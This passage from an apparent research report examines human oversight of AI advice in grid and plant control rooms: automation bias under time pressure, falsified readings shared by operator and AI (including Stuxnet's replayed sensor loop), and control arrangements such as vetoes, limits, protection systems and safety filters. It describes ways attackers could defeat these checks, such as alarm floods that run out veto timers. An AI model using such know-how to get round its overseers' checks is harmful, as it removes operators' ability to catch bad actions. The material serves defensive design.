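| Advice shown first | 41% and 59% | 76 and 41 | 0.77 and 0.74 |
| Advice shown after the person's first answer | 36% and 44% | 79 and 55 | 0.79 and 0.76 |

When the advice came first, time pressure clearly made people follow more of the bad advice. Their average score hardly fell, because most of the advice was good. The average score of people without AI fell far more. A utility that looked only at average results could conclude that the AI had solved the problem of time pressure, and miss that its operators had become worse at rejecting bad advice.

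An earlier experiment with 159 people found an increase from 51% to 56%, which was not significant. Each participant worked both with and without the timer. Those who started with the timer kept answering quickly after it was removed, which made the two conditions more alike. If operators behave the same way, they could carry habits from emergency drills into quiet shifts, when they have plenty of time to check.

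The evidence from skilled workers is more reassuring about how often automation bias occurs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) studied 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. Half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

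Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias only if the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the expert then moved to the wrong side too. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but with so few cases the difference is suggestive at best.

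The experts did rely on the AI more when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the expert's first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant change. Psychologists call this pull towards a number already on the screen anchoring. It can move an estimate part of the way towards a wrong answer even if the person never fully accepts it.

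The 7% here and the 59% in the puzzle experiment measure different things. Swaroop and colleagues calculated the 59% only from cases in which the advice was poor, and included people who would have been wrong anyway. The 7% from Rosbach and colleagues is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so it would be higher if it covered only wrong advice. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two sittings, because no group repeated the task without the AI.

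People sometimes rely on automation less when time is short, according to Rosbach and colleagues, who cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey. In its two experiments, participants searched luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, alone or with an aid of higher or lower reliability. When the advice came first, the shorter time reduced performance with and without the aid. In both experiments, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. When an aid makes ordinary errors, adding a hurried human checker can therefore make the results worse.

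### Control rooms and floods of alarms

Control-room operators usually face several decisions at once. A single fault can set off dozens of alarms, because every affected flow, pressure and temperature crosses its own limit. If 30 alarms arrive in five minutes, the operator has ten seconds for each, whereas under the industry standard for plant alarms, one every ten minutes is acceptable. Operators who have learned that most alarms are false have another reason not to look closely.

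Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested AI advice with 47 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The participants handled three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, such as a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank. All had on-screen procedures for each alarm. One group also had an AI panel that named the likely cause, showed the relevant steps and suggested exact control settings.

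The group with the AI reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately, had fewer alarms to deal with, and reported a lower workload. But they had lower situation awareness, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures. The two groups were similarly successful at recovering the plant, and their failures had similar consequences.

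The group without the AI scored higher for overall performance, but Abbas and colleagues define that measure once by recovery time and once by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. The AI group recovered faster, so its lower score is hard to interpret. Abbas and colleagues also average over the scenarios and mostly report which group scored higher, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

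The third scenario added an alarm flood. A cooling problem required a worker on site, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime. Participants with the AI struggled to recover the plant and follow the suggested settings precisely. The AI seems to have reduced the workload when there was one problem to solve but helped less when there were several at once, which is when an operator would most need help.

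Abbas and colleagues also describe a more favourable experiment, in which a support tool for nuclear plants reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds like those of new operators.

### Skills that fade without practice

People who no longer do a task take longer to check advice about it. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes aviation research showing that automation weakened operators' skills through disuse and left them to monitor passively, which people do poorly.

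A grid operator who once worked out remedies for 200 overloads a year might now work out only the ten that the software couldn't solve. In the earlier example of the overloaded line, the operator had six minutes to diagnose the problem and choose a remedy. If lack of practice lengthens the diagnosis from four minutes to six, no time remains to choose. Skill loss can therefore create time pressure even though the decision window hasn't changed.

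In the review's clearest numerical result, students who practised with generative AI did better during practice than classmates who had never used it, but 17% worse in an exam without it. These students probably never learned the skill, rather than learning it and losing it, so the result is better evidence of a risk for trainee operators than for experienced ones.

### Do experts resist bad advice better?

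Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for people doing their own jobs, but the evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares studies of people who analysed data with AI support. Many of the studies found automation bias and others found little or none, and the findings conflicted even for experts working in their own field. Experts depend less on the AI's explanation of a particular recommendation because they can often decide from the raw data, whereas a novice may have little to go on apart from the recommendation.

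In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Military training may also help people reject wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public received wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it, after adjustment for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds.

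Many experiments use participants with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that online workers may put little effort into their answers. About a third of the studies it reviewed used a simulated AI, which people may not treat like a real one.

Still, expertise offers only partial protection. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, although they could examine the tissue image themselves. Grid operators can't look at the current in a line, so their expertise helps them notice bad readings only if the readings on the screen conflict.

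There is little direct evidence from professional operators. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents direct aircraft in a simulator, on displays that showed which other aircraft the agents considered relevant. They noticed that one agent was too cautious about an aircraft catching up with another that was only 12 knots slower. This shows that experts can diagnose an AI's mistake if the display reveals what the AI responded to. But the controllers were commenting aloud on a simulation and did not have to decide whether to approve an action before a deadline.

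*Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (Andersen, 2018) re-examined data on five crews of licensed nuclear operators in emergencies that their written procedures didn't fully cover. It found signs of biased decisions, though no AI was involved. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) noted that diagnostic AI models perform well, but that researchers have said little about how to present their diagnoses to nuclear operators.

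Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe AI decision support in power grid control rooms as still in its infancy, so there are few users to study. None of these studies measured how often a grid operator with only a few minutes to act would follow wrong AI advice.

### Judging first and seeing the advice second

One remedy is to hide the advice until the person has made a judgement. This should prevent anchoring, because the person sees no number to start from.

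Several results support showing AI advice after people have assessed the case themselves. In the second luggage experiment, aided participants received advice after their own inspection, and the shorter time reduced performance only for participants without an aid. In the puzzle experiment, people under the timer followed 44% of the poor advice when it came second and 59% when it came first. Agudo and colleagues found a similar benefit without a time limit. Participants judged the guilt of fictional defendants from witness statements, and incorrect AI assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgement.

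The contrary evidence comes from *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025), in which participants identified objects in road scenes within a few seconds. Some saw the AI's markings from the start, while others answered first and reconsidered if the AI disagreed.

| Time limit | Wrong, person alone | Wrong, AI first | Wrong, person first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 15% | 22% | 32% |
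| 8 seconds | 15% | 19% | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 18% | 30% |

Judging first gave worse results than seeing the AI's answer first at every time limit. Söffker and Shyshova suggest that extra coordination and misunderstandings might explain why teamwork didn't consistently help. People working alone did far worse with ten seconds than with eight, which suggests that something besides time differed between the conditions. The experiment is a reason to be cautious about judging first, but probably not to abandon it.

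With a timer running, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw it immediately. An operator with several minutes can spare the extra 14 seconds. In a control room, however, making a real first judgement means doing the diagnosis, and an operator without time for that will only be guessing before seeing the advice.

Software could also slow down only the people who need it. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who followed a lot of poor advice early on usually kept doing so. On hard puzzles under time pressure, showing these participants the advice second raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%. The other participants gained little. This was an exploratory analysis, so a utility would need to test the idea on its own operators before relying on it.

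### Explanations and practice with failures

A clear explanation might let people check advice faster, but it also takes time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission after either 25 or 12 seconds. Participants used the advice better when they had more information about the aid's reasoning. They used it worse under the shorter limit, and the extra information didn't remove that effect.

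How much detail a display should show depends on when people will read it. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* tested displays that controllers could study as they watched. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a related system that lets controllers replay each conflict between aircraft and see which solution the software chose. Its designers intend this detail for training and validation because they think it would burden controllers unnecessarily during routine work.

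Pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) cared more about how the information fitted their own plan than about how the AI worked. Five of them valued being able to change the criteria behind a recommendation. A useful display for the grid operator might show which meter the advice depends on most, so the operator knows where to look first. A long account of the model's reasoning would be less useful with four minutes left.

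Another approach is to let people experience the software's mistakes in training. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants used a decision aid in a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail on rare occasions during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training didn't eliminate the risk. Simulator sessions with harmful plans, suggested earlier as a test of oversight, could therefore also serve as training.

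Training may not be enough if checking still takes a lot of effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Putting a second meter next to the AI's recommendation, instead of three screens away, could therefore be as valuable as another warning about automation bias.

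### A minimum of five seconds?

A rule could guarantee people some time to check an AI's advice. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US policy organisation ARI, proposes requiring at least five seconds between an AI's recommendation to use lethal force and the resulting attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against incoming rockets and shells would be exempt because they have to act faster.

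ARI derives the five-second figure partly from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of the traffic around them. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. Five seconds is in the middle of that range.

The other evidence is less convincing. ARI takes an upper limit from research in which position data arriving about ten seconds late made it harder to identify friendly forces. That shows the harm of old data, not the harm of extra time to think. ARI also cites the Iraq war incident in which a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The operator had less than ten seconds and failed to stop the attack. ARI acknowledges that this doesn't prove five seconds would have been enough.

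The number is a poor guide for control rooms. A driver can look up, see the road directly and steer or brake, but a grid operator has to compare instruments, find out which line has tripped and perhaps run a load-flow study, which took four minutes in the earlier example. Even on a task designed for the laboratory, people in the vehicle experiment used advice less accurately with 12 seconds than with 25.

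The rule would be harmful for the fastest decisions. Protection equipment that must clear a fault in 80 milliseconds can't wait five seconds for a person, so a version for power grids would need exemptions like those for incoming rockets. The rule would also guarantee only a delay, since an operator dealing with 30 alarms might spend the five seconds on another screen.

Specifying a minimum time is still useful, particularly since Article 14 of the AI Act contains none, but the minimum should be based on the task. A utility could give operators the same harmful recommendations with one, two, four and eight minutes to respond, and record how many they refuse. If refusals level off at four minutes, an approval made under a much shorter limit can hardly be called a check. ARI describes its five seconds as a minimum that commanders can raise, but designers can easily end up aiming for whatever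 number a rule contains.

### Errors that nobody chose

No attacker chose the errors in these experiments on advice. Swaroop and colleagues chose the poor recommendations at random, and Rosbach and colleagues used mistakes that a real model made. Agudo and colleagues came closest in their first experiment, because the supposed AI was right about two defendants before it was wrong about the third. But the wrong answer was the opposite of what the witnesses suggested, so a careful reader could spot it.

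An attacker could wait until operators had trusted the software for months, then use it during an alarm flood to give a harmful recommendation that looks routine. Laboratory error rates probably underestimate how often people would accept such advice, though these experiments can't show by how much. Participants in the experiments also had accurate evidence to check the advice against. The luggage images were real and the aliens' symptoms were correct, so anyone who looked carefully had a chance of finding the mistake. An operator whose meters show the same false data the AI received may not have that chance, however much time is available.

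## When the operator and the AI rely on the same false data

An attacker who falsifies a meter misleads both the operator and the software if both rely on its reading. For example, an operator may read 1,150 megawatts on the screen and then receive advice to shift generation. If the software computed that advice from the same reading, the advice does not give the operator a second, independent reason to act.

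### Independent evidence and common-cause failure

Independent evidence is information that an attack on the AI's data would not also have changed. Whether a source qualifies depends on the threat model. An attacker who can reach only the control centre's network cannot alter readings from a second instrument on its own cable, but one who can also enter the substation might.

Safety engineers have long dealt with the same problem where no attacker is involved. They install spare components so that one failure does no harm, but a single cause can disable the spares too. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures "from shared root causes". *On the definition of common-cause failures* found no standard definition, though such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy. The University of Idaho's *Common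 cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and poor maintenance among typical causes.

Suppose each of three pressure gauges fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But if 5% of each gauge's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a technician calibrating them against the same faulty instrument, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses. Manipulated data can have the same effect, except that an attacker chooses when it happens.

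### How much a human check removes

Under human approval, a harmful recommendation takes effect only if the AI produces it and the person accepts it:

P(harmful action) = P(AI wrong) × P(person accepts | AI wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". In this invented example, an AI gives harmful advice in 1% of cases, or 100 of 10,000 recommendations.

| What the person sees | Harmful advice accepted | Harmful actions per 10,000 recommendations | Share of all recommendations |
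|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 20% | 20 | 0.2% |
| The same false readings as the AI | 95% | 95 | 0.95% |

The same operator prevents 80 harmful actions in the first row and five in the second. A utility can't use an operator's general error rate in this formula, so it needs the operator's error rate when the AI is wrong because of false data they both rely on.

Adding a second reviewer has the same limitation. If two people each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only four of the 100 harmful recommendations get past both. But if both look at the same false readings, the second will accept nearly everything the first accepted. If the second accepts 99% of those cases, 94 harmful recommendations still get through.

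A small number of attacks can also cause a large share of the harm. If 90 of the 100 errors are ordinary and ten come from falsified data, the operator lets through an average of 18 ordinary errors and 9.5 errors from falsified data. Falsified data then cause a tenth of the errors but about a third of the harmful actions. A test that included only ordinary errors would not show this.

### Different displays, same data

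An engineer can check whether two sources are independent by tracing both back to the instruments to see where their paths meet. The operator's screen still shows the correct values if an attacker alters only the AI's data after the paths split, but altering the data before the split makes every display downstream wrong.

*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a digital twin, a live software model of a nuclear plant, and a simulated attack that replaced a cooling-water temperature of about 15°C with a false 200°C. The false value passed through the controller into the twin, which marked the sensor bright red. An operator who checked the reading against the twin would have seen the same false temperature.

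Two checks of different kinds can also fail together. Hoque and colleagues trained their attack detector separately on simulated network traffic and on the mismatch between measurements and the grid equations. Each version missed nearly all the attacks that the other caught, so combining them covered both weaknesses. But when the false data fitted the equations, the combination detected 6% of attacks, no better than either version alone.

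### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of false readings reaching people and control software at the same time. It involved no AI. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used the malware's code and information about the plant to reconstruct what the attackers were trying to do.

Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that excess gas pressure can damage. A protection system released excess pressure and isolated centrifuges that vibrated. The larger of Stuxnet's two attack routines took over this system's controllers, each of which handled up to 984 centrifuges, and cut the legitimate control program off from the real signals. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The control program, the alarm software and the control-room screens all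 received the recording, so none could be used to check the others.

It is less clear how much damage Stuxnet did. Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a major problem directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. But officials close to the IAEA told the institute that up to 10% of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year.

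That high failure rate would also have made the attack harder to recognise. Broken centrifuges were physical evidence that a recording couldn't hide, but at a failure rate of 10% a year, a group of 984 loses about two a week without any attack. Langner describes control-room screens that routinely showed isolated centrifuges. Independent evidence is less useful for detecting an attack when ordinary faults look the same.

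Attackers built and released Stuxnet, software designed to feed false normal readings to a plant's controls, alarms and operators at once. An AI monitor that read only those signals would have received the same false readings, though it might have noticed that they were a looped recording, because the noise in real readings doesn't repeat exactly. The case doesn't show how often operators would accept an AI's advice under such conditions.

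### Where to find independent evidence in time

In the earlier overloaded-line example, the operator had six minutes to diagnose the problem and choose a remedy. The times below are rough assumptions for such a situation, and a utility would have to measure its own.

| Source | Time to get an answer | When it isn't independent |
|---|---|---|
| Separately wired sensor with its own display | Under 30 seconds | The attacker can reach both sensors, or both displays use the same controller |
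| Physical balance | Seconds if automated, several minutes by hand | The attacker can alter every reading in the balance |
| Neighbouring operator's measurements | 2 to 5 minutes by phone | The neighbour's figure comes from the same meter |
| Inspection by staff already on site | 5 to 15 minutes | They read a local screen that shows the same false data |
| Inspection of an unstaffed site | An hour or more | As above |

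Only the first two fit comfortably into six minutes, and engineers have to install both beforehand. A phone call may fit if the neighbour answers at once. Inspection is usually too slow for an overloaded line, but it suits a generator that the AI expects to fail in 30 days.

A physical balance compares readings that are linked by a law of nature. For example, if 100 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank and 60 flow out, the tank gains 40 cubic metres an hour. If the tank's floor area is 50 square metres, the level must rise by 80 centimetres an hour, or about 1.3 centimetres a minute. If the gauge shows a constant level and is accurate to two centimetres, the mismatch becomes visible after about a minute and a half. An attacker can avoid detection by falsifying the flow readings as well, so at least one of the readings should be beyond the attacker's reach.

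*Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (2019) used data from a water-plant testbed to check a model of this kind. The model accurately predicted a tank's true level while an attack falsified the level sensor. The model was meant for studying how an attack's effects spread through a plant, so the result supports the principle but doesn't show how well such a model would detect attacks in daily use.

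Operators can also make a small, safe change and see whether the readings respond as they should, which they won't if an attacker is only replaying recorded data. A more capable attacker could calculate a plausible response, however, and in an emergency the operator may not have a safe change to make.

When the sources disagree, the operator needs to know which one to trust. In the earlier example with three meters, the only correct reading looked faulty because the other two agreed. Engineers can decide beforehand which instrument takes priority in a suspected attack. Otherwise the operator may see the warning and still misread the situation. Hall, Joe and Miyake (2023) describe how the operators at Three Mile Island had alarms and other warning signs but didn't understand that the reactor was losing coolant.

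### Why an explanation adds no independent evidence

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes Stuxnet as an attack on operators' trust in their screens. It proposes supporting operators with explainable AI, which shows them the software's reasoning. But reasoning from a false reading still leads to a false conclusion, even when operators can see every step. For example, if a false reading puts the load on a line at 1,150 megawatts and the line's limit is 1,000, the software may report an overload and explain, with no error in its reasoning, that shifting 150 megawatts would remove it.

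Let x′ be the falsified readings and g(x′) the explanation computed from them. The operator wants to know whether the line is overloaded or safe. By Bayes' rule, the explanation changes the odds of an overload by the factor

P(g(x′) | overloaded, x′) / P(g(x′) | safe, x′)

Once x′ is fixed, the software produces the same explanation whether the line is overloaded or safe, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A language model might word the explanation differently each time, but the variation doesn't depend on the state of the line. Hoque and colleagues make the same point about attack detectors, noting that no function of the input can recover information the input doesn't contain.

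The calculation assumes that the operator has already taken in every reading. Real operators haven't, so an explanation can still help by pointing out a conflict they overlooked. Explanations can also expose a badly trained model. Hoque and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and found that their detector relied most on the number of network packets and their total size. They warned that these might reflect how each recording was made rather than the attack. SHAP could reveal this possible flaw in the model but not that the readings were false.

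An explanation would be more useful during an attack if it also included information from outside the readings. For example, an operator who was told that the advice depends mainly on meter 12, and that no separately wired instrument has confirmed that meter today, would know what to check. A longer account of why 1,150 exceeds 1,000 might only make the false reading more convincing.

### Experiments with falsified readings

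Few experiments have shown professional operators falsified readings, and none of those described here also gave the operators AI advice based on the false data.

The study closest to control-room conditions is a pilot reported in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019). One crew of two licensed operators worked through simulated faults over three days. The analysis covered six scenarios in which the reactor lost coolant. The displays were accurate in two and falsely showed normal conditions in four.

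The reactor core always had enough cooling, and the false displays didn't significantly change the operators' ratings of their workload or performance. The crew noticed that some indicators didn't respond properly to their actions and joked about a cyberattack. They relied mainly on written procedures, and said they would normally follow these first and diagnose the problem once the plant was stable. Adams (2019) adds, in conference slides with the same title, that the plant's automation sometimes intervened before the operators did.

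These results are encouraging but prove little, because there was only one crew and it completed the scenarios with accurate data first, while still getting used to the simulator. The automatic protection also kept working. Stuxnet's larger routine attacked the protection system, and a similar attack here would have removed much of the help this crew had.

The view from the window gives pilots another source of evidence. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) tested 30 airline pilots in a simulator. In one scenario, a false radio signal guided the aircraft down a path that was too high. Lights beside the runway, which don't depend on that signal, show pilots whether they are at the right height.

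Of the 30 pilots, 26 abandoned the first landing and four landed safely by sight. Those who abandoned it did so at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. The false signal was therefore hard to recognise until late, but these pilots still had other ways to land and most often switched to satellite navigation. Several pilots said bad weather would make the attack harder to deal with. All 30 knew the study was about cyberattacks.

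When the collision-avoidance equipment warned of aircraft that didn't exist, 26 pilots reduced its alert level, usually after following four or five false instructions. Eleven of the 26 put it on standby, which also removed its protection against real aircraft. An attacker can therefore do harm even after people recognise that the data is false, by making them give up a source they still need.

In an experiment with simulated drones, 36 people compared each drone's reported position with live video from its camera, which the attacks didn't alter. After a warning of possible tampering, they correctly identified 78% of real attacks and 84% of false alarms. They had no specialist training in this, so an independent source of information can be useful even to beginners. But they knew when to look because of the warning, and operators facing a hidden attack may not get one.

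*Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers could spot false surveillance data, such as duplicate aircraft or wrong altitudes. Controllers gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong or missing ones. All eight scored below zero in both measured 25-minute sessions, though their average rose from −391 to −199 after a training video. Practice alone might explain the improvement, because no group repeated the task without the video.

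The controllers also couldn't make some of their usual checks in the simulator. They typed instructions instead of speaking to pilots by radio, and one said that equipment at work would help distinguish a pilot's error from an attack. The lack of such evidence may therefore explain the low scores as much as a lack of skill does.

None of these experiments can establish the 95% figure in the acceptance formula. The simulator tests suggested earlier could measure it if operators received the same harmful AI recommendation in two sessions, once with accurate displays and once with displays that match the AI's false data. A third session could add one separately wired instrument to the false displays, to test how many more operators then refuse the recommendation in time.

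## Control arrangements for decisions that cannot wait

A separately wired instrument helps only if the operator has time to read it. When there isn't time, a utility has to decide beforehand who or what may act, on which data, and who can intervene. The table lists five arrangements, with rough judgements of the shortest decision window each suits in a control room. A utility can combine several of them.

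| Arrangement | Shortest window it suits | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Several minutes | No action |
| Human veto with a timer | Several minutes | The AI's action goes ahead |
| Pre-authorised limits | Seconds or less, depending on the equipment | Actions within the limits go ahead |
| Independent protection | Tens of milliseconds | The protection still acts |
| Fallback | A second or less if automatic, minutes if manual | An automatic fallback takes over; a manual one doesn't |

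### Human approval

Under human approval, the software detects a problem, works out one or more remedies and displays them. The command goes out only after the operator has checked the remedies against other evidence and accepted one. GridOptions, the Dutch tool for congested power lines, works this way. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that it works up to 24 hours ahead, so its users can often check a plan well before they need it, and they want the tool to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone gives it more authority.

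In the earlier example, responding to the overloaded line took all 15 of the available minutes. A separately wired meter that cut diagnosis from four minutes to one would reduce the total to 12, and a remedy that works as soon as the switches move would save another five. Approval is unlikely to work properly in much less than the remaining seven minutes unless the operator has studied the plan beforehand.

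Operators must approve any action before it reaches the equipment, but they choose from options the software selects. False data that both the operators and the software rely on can lead operators to approve a harmful plan. An attacker can also do harm just by keeping operators busy, because even a good remedy can't be carried out until someone approves it.

### Human veto with a timer

With a veto, the software announces an action and starts a countdown. It acts when the countdown ends unless the operator has pressed stop. For the overloaded line, the countdown can last at most six minutes.

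An operator needs just as long to recognise a bad plan with a veto as with approval. A veto saves time when the plan is good and the operator is busy elsewhere, because the plan goes ahead without a response. An attacker could exploit this by setting off 30 alarms just before a harmful action, so that the countdown runs out before the operator reads the plan. The software could allow only one countdown at a time, but then several genuine faults would have to queue.

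Managers decide beforehand which actions may run after a countdown unless an operator vetoes them, and how long the countdown lasts. This arrangement works best for actions that are easy to reverse, since an operator who notices too late can still undo them.

### Pre-authorised limits

Engineers first study which actions are safe under which conditions, then set limits on the size, speed, location and duration of the AI's actions. The software checks proposed actions against these limits, carries out those that fit, and passes the rest to a person or a fallback. The check takes almost no time, so the shortest decision window this arrangement can meet depends on the sensors and equipment. People decide the limits and conditions, which can give them more control than approving an action in ten seconds, as argued earlier.

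An attacker may be able to repeat a permitted action until it does harm. A controller allowed to shift 30 megawatts per command, with no limit on the number of commands, can shift 300 megawatts with ten commands. A limit on the total shifted per hour would prevent this. The attacker may also fake the condition on which the permission depends, for example by making a parallel line appear to be in service after it has tripped.

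Limits on what an AI may do alone can depend on how much is at stake. *Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting the AI act alone in safe situations and calling on a person in critical ones. This should save the person's attention for the decisions that need it, but critical situations often allow the least time to respond. An attacker would also try to make a critical situation look safe so that the AI keeps acting alone.

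### Independent protection

An independent protection system has its own sensors and logic and can override the AI without anyone's permission. It compares measurements of the equipment with a threshold and, if necessary, disconnects the equipment or replaces the AI's command. People choose the settings beforehand and decide who may switch the system off.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system on the F-16 fighter jet. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called three times over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same design can override an AI instead of a human pilot,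 because it doesn't depend on how the main controller reaches its decisions.

Its designers also had to decide when it should step in. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when pulling up could still prevent a crash. The pilot therefore has until then to act.

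A safeguard has to be designed differently from the system it protects. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern about common-cause failure and design diversity is the established defence. A second copy of the same AI would therefore add little protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes using different algorithms or different kinds of sensors, so that fewer failures affect both the safeguard and the system it protects.

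An attacker who reaches the protection system can disable it, as Stuxnet's larger routine was built to do. An attacker can also feed it false signs of danger so that it disconnects healthy equipment. Repeated false trips may persuade people to switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to turn off the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS).

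### Fallback

A fallback is a simpler automatic or manual mode that takes over when the AI is unavailable or no longer trusted. A monitor transfers control to the fallback when it detects missing signals, implausible values or broken limits, and the fallback runs until a person or a preset rule returns control to the AI. An automatic fallback that already runs alongside the AI can take over almost at once, while a manual one takes minutes and depends on operators who still practise the task.

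People decide what triggers the fallback and when the AI may resume control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" systems, which return control to the AI as soon as the danger signal clears, from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate condition, such as a person's decision. Unlatched systems can switch back and forth rapidly and wear out equipment. An attacker who can make a reading hover around the threshold could cause this switching.

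False data that look normal may never trigger the fallback. An attacker might also trigger the fallback because the simpler mode performs worse or uses a gauge that the attacker controls.

### The safety filter

A safety filter combines an automatic check with a fallback. The AI proposes an action, and the filter uses a model of the equipment to predict the resulting state. If that state is within safe bounds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a simpler controller, which engineers have verified, acts instead. In symbols, the equipment receives

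u if F(x, u) is in S, and b(x) otherwise

where x is the current state, u the AI's proposal, F the prediction, S the set of safe states and b the simpler controller.

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the design separates an AI's capability from its authority, and the simpler controller doesn't have to match the AI's performance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the AI without verifying the filter again.

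S contains only states from which the simpler controller can still keep the system within its limits, so it must leave out some states that break no limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

Suppose an AI sets the inflow of a water tank with a floor area of 50 square metres and a level limit of 4.0 metres. The town draws 30 cubic metres an hour, and the inflow can reach 150. The AI proposes a new inflow every ten minutes. The inlet valve opens at once, but water keeps flowing for two minutes after a command to close, so the filter has to allow for 12 minutes of inflow. At full inflow the tank gains 120 cubic metres an hour, so in 12 minutes it gains 24 cubic metres and the level rises by 0.48 metres.

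If the level is 3.50 metres, it can reach 3.98 before the valve shuts, so the filter lets the proposal through. If the level is 3.55 metres, it would be 3.95 after ten minutes, still within the limit, but would reach 4.03 before the valve could stop the flow. The filter therefore rejects the proposal, and the simpler controller closes the valve.

Some filters change the AI's proposed action just enough to make it safe instead of rejecting it. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) looks for a complete safe plan whose first step is as close as possible to the AI's proposal. In the related method of *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), the controller follows the last safe plan if it can't find a new one.

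The filter depends on an accurate model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail, and they add a way to recover. In the tank example, if the town suddenly stops drawing water, the level rises from 3.50 to 4.10 metres in 12 minutes, although the filter predicted 3.98.

### When the level reading is doubtful

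The filter's protection also depends on how accurately it estimates the current state. If an attacker makes the gauge show 3.0 metres when the true level is 3.7, the filter predicts a peak of 3.48 metres and allows full inflow. The tank then exceeds its limit in under eight minutes.

A stricter rule allows an action only if it is safe for every state that the trusted readings permit:

F(x, u) is in S for every x in P

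where P is the set of those possible states. Suppose a worker measured the level by hand an hour ago and found 2.8 metres. Separately wired flow meters show that the tank has gained 30 cubic metres since, give or take 15. The level has therefore risen by 0.3 to 0.9 metres and is now between 3.1 and 3.7, whatever the gauge shows.

| Proposed inflow, cubic metres an hour | Peak if the level is 3.1 m | Peak if the level is 3.7 m | Result |
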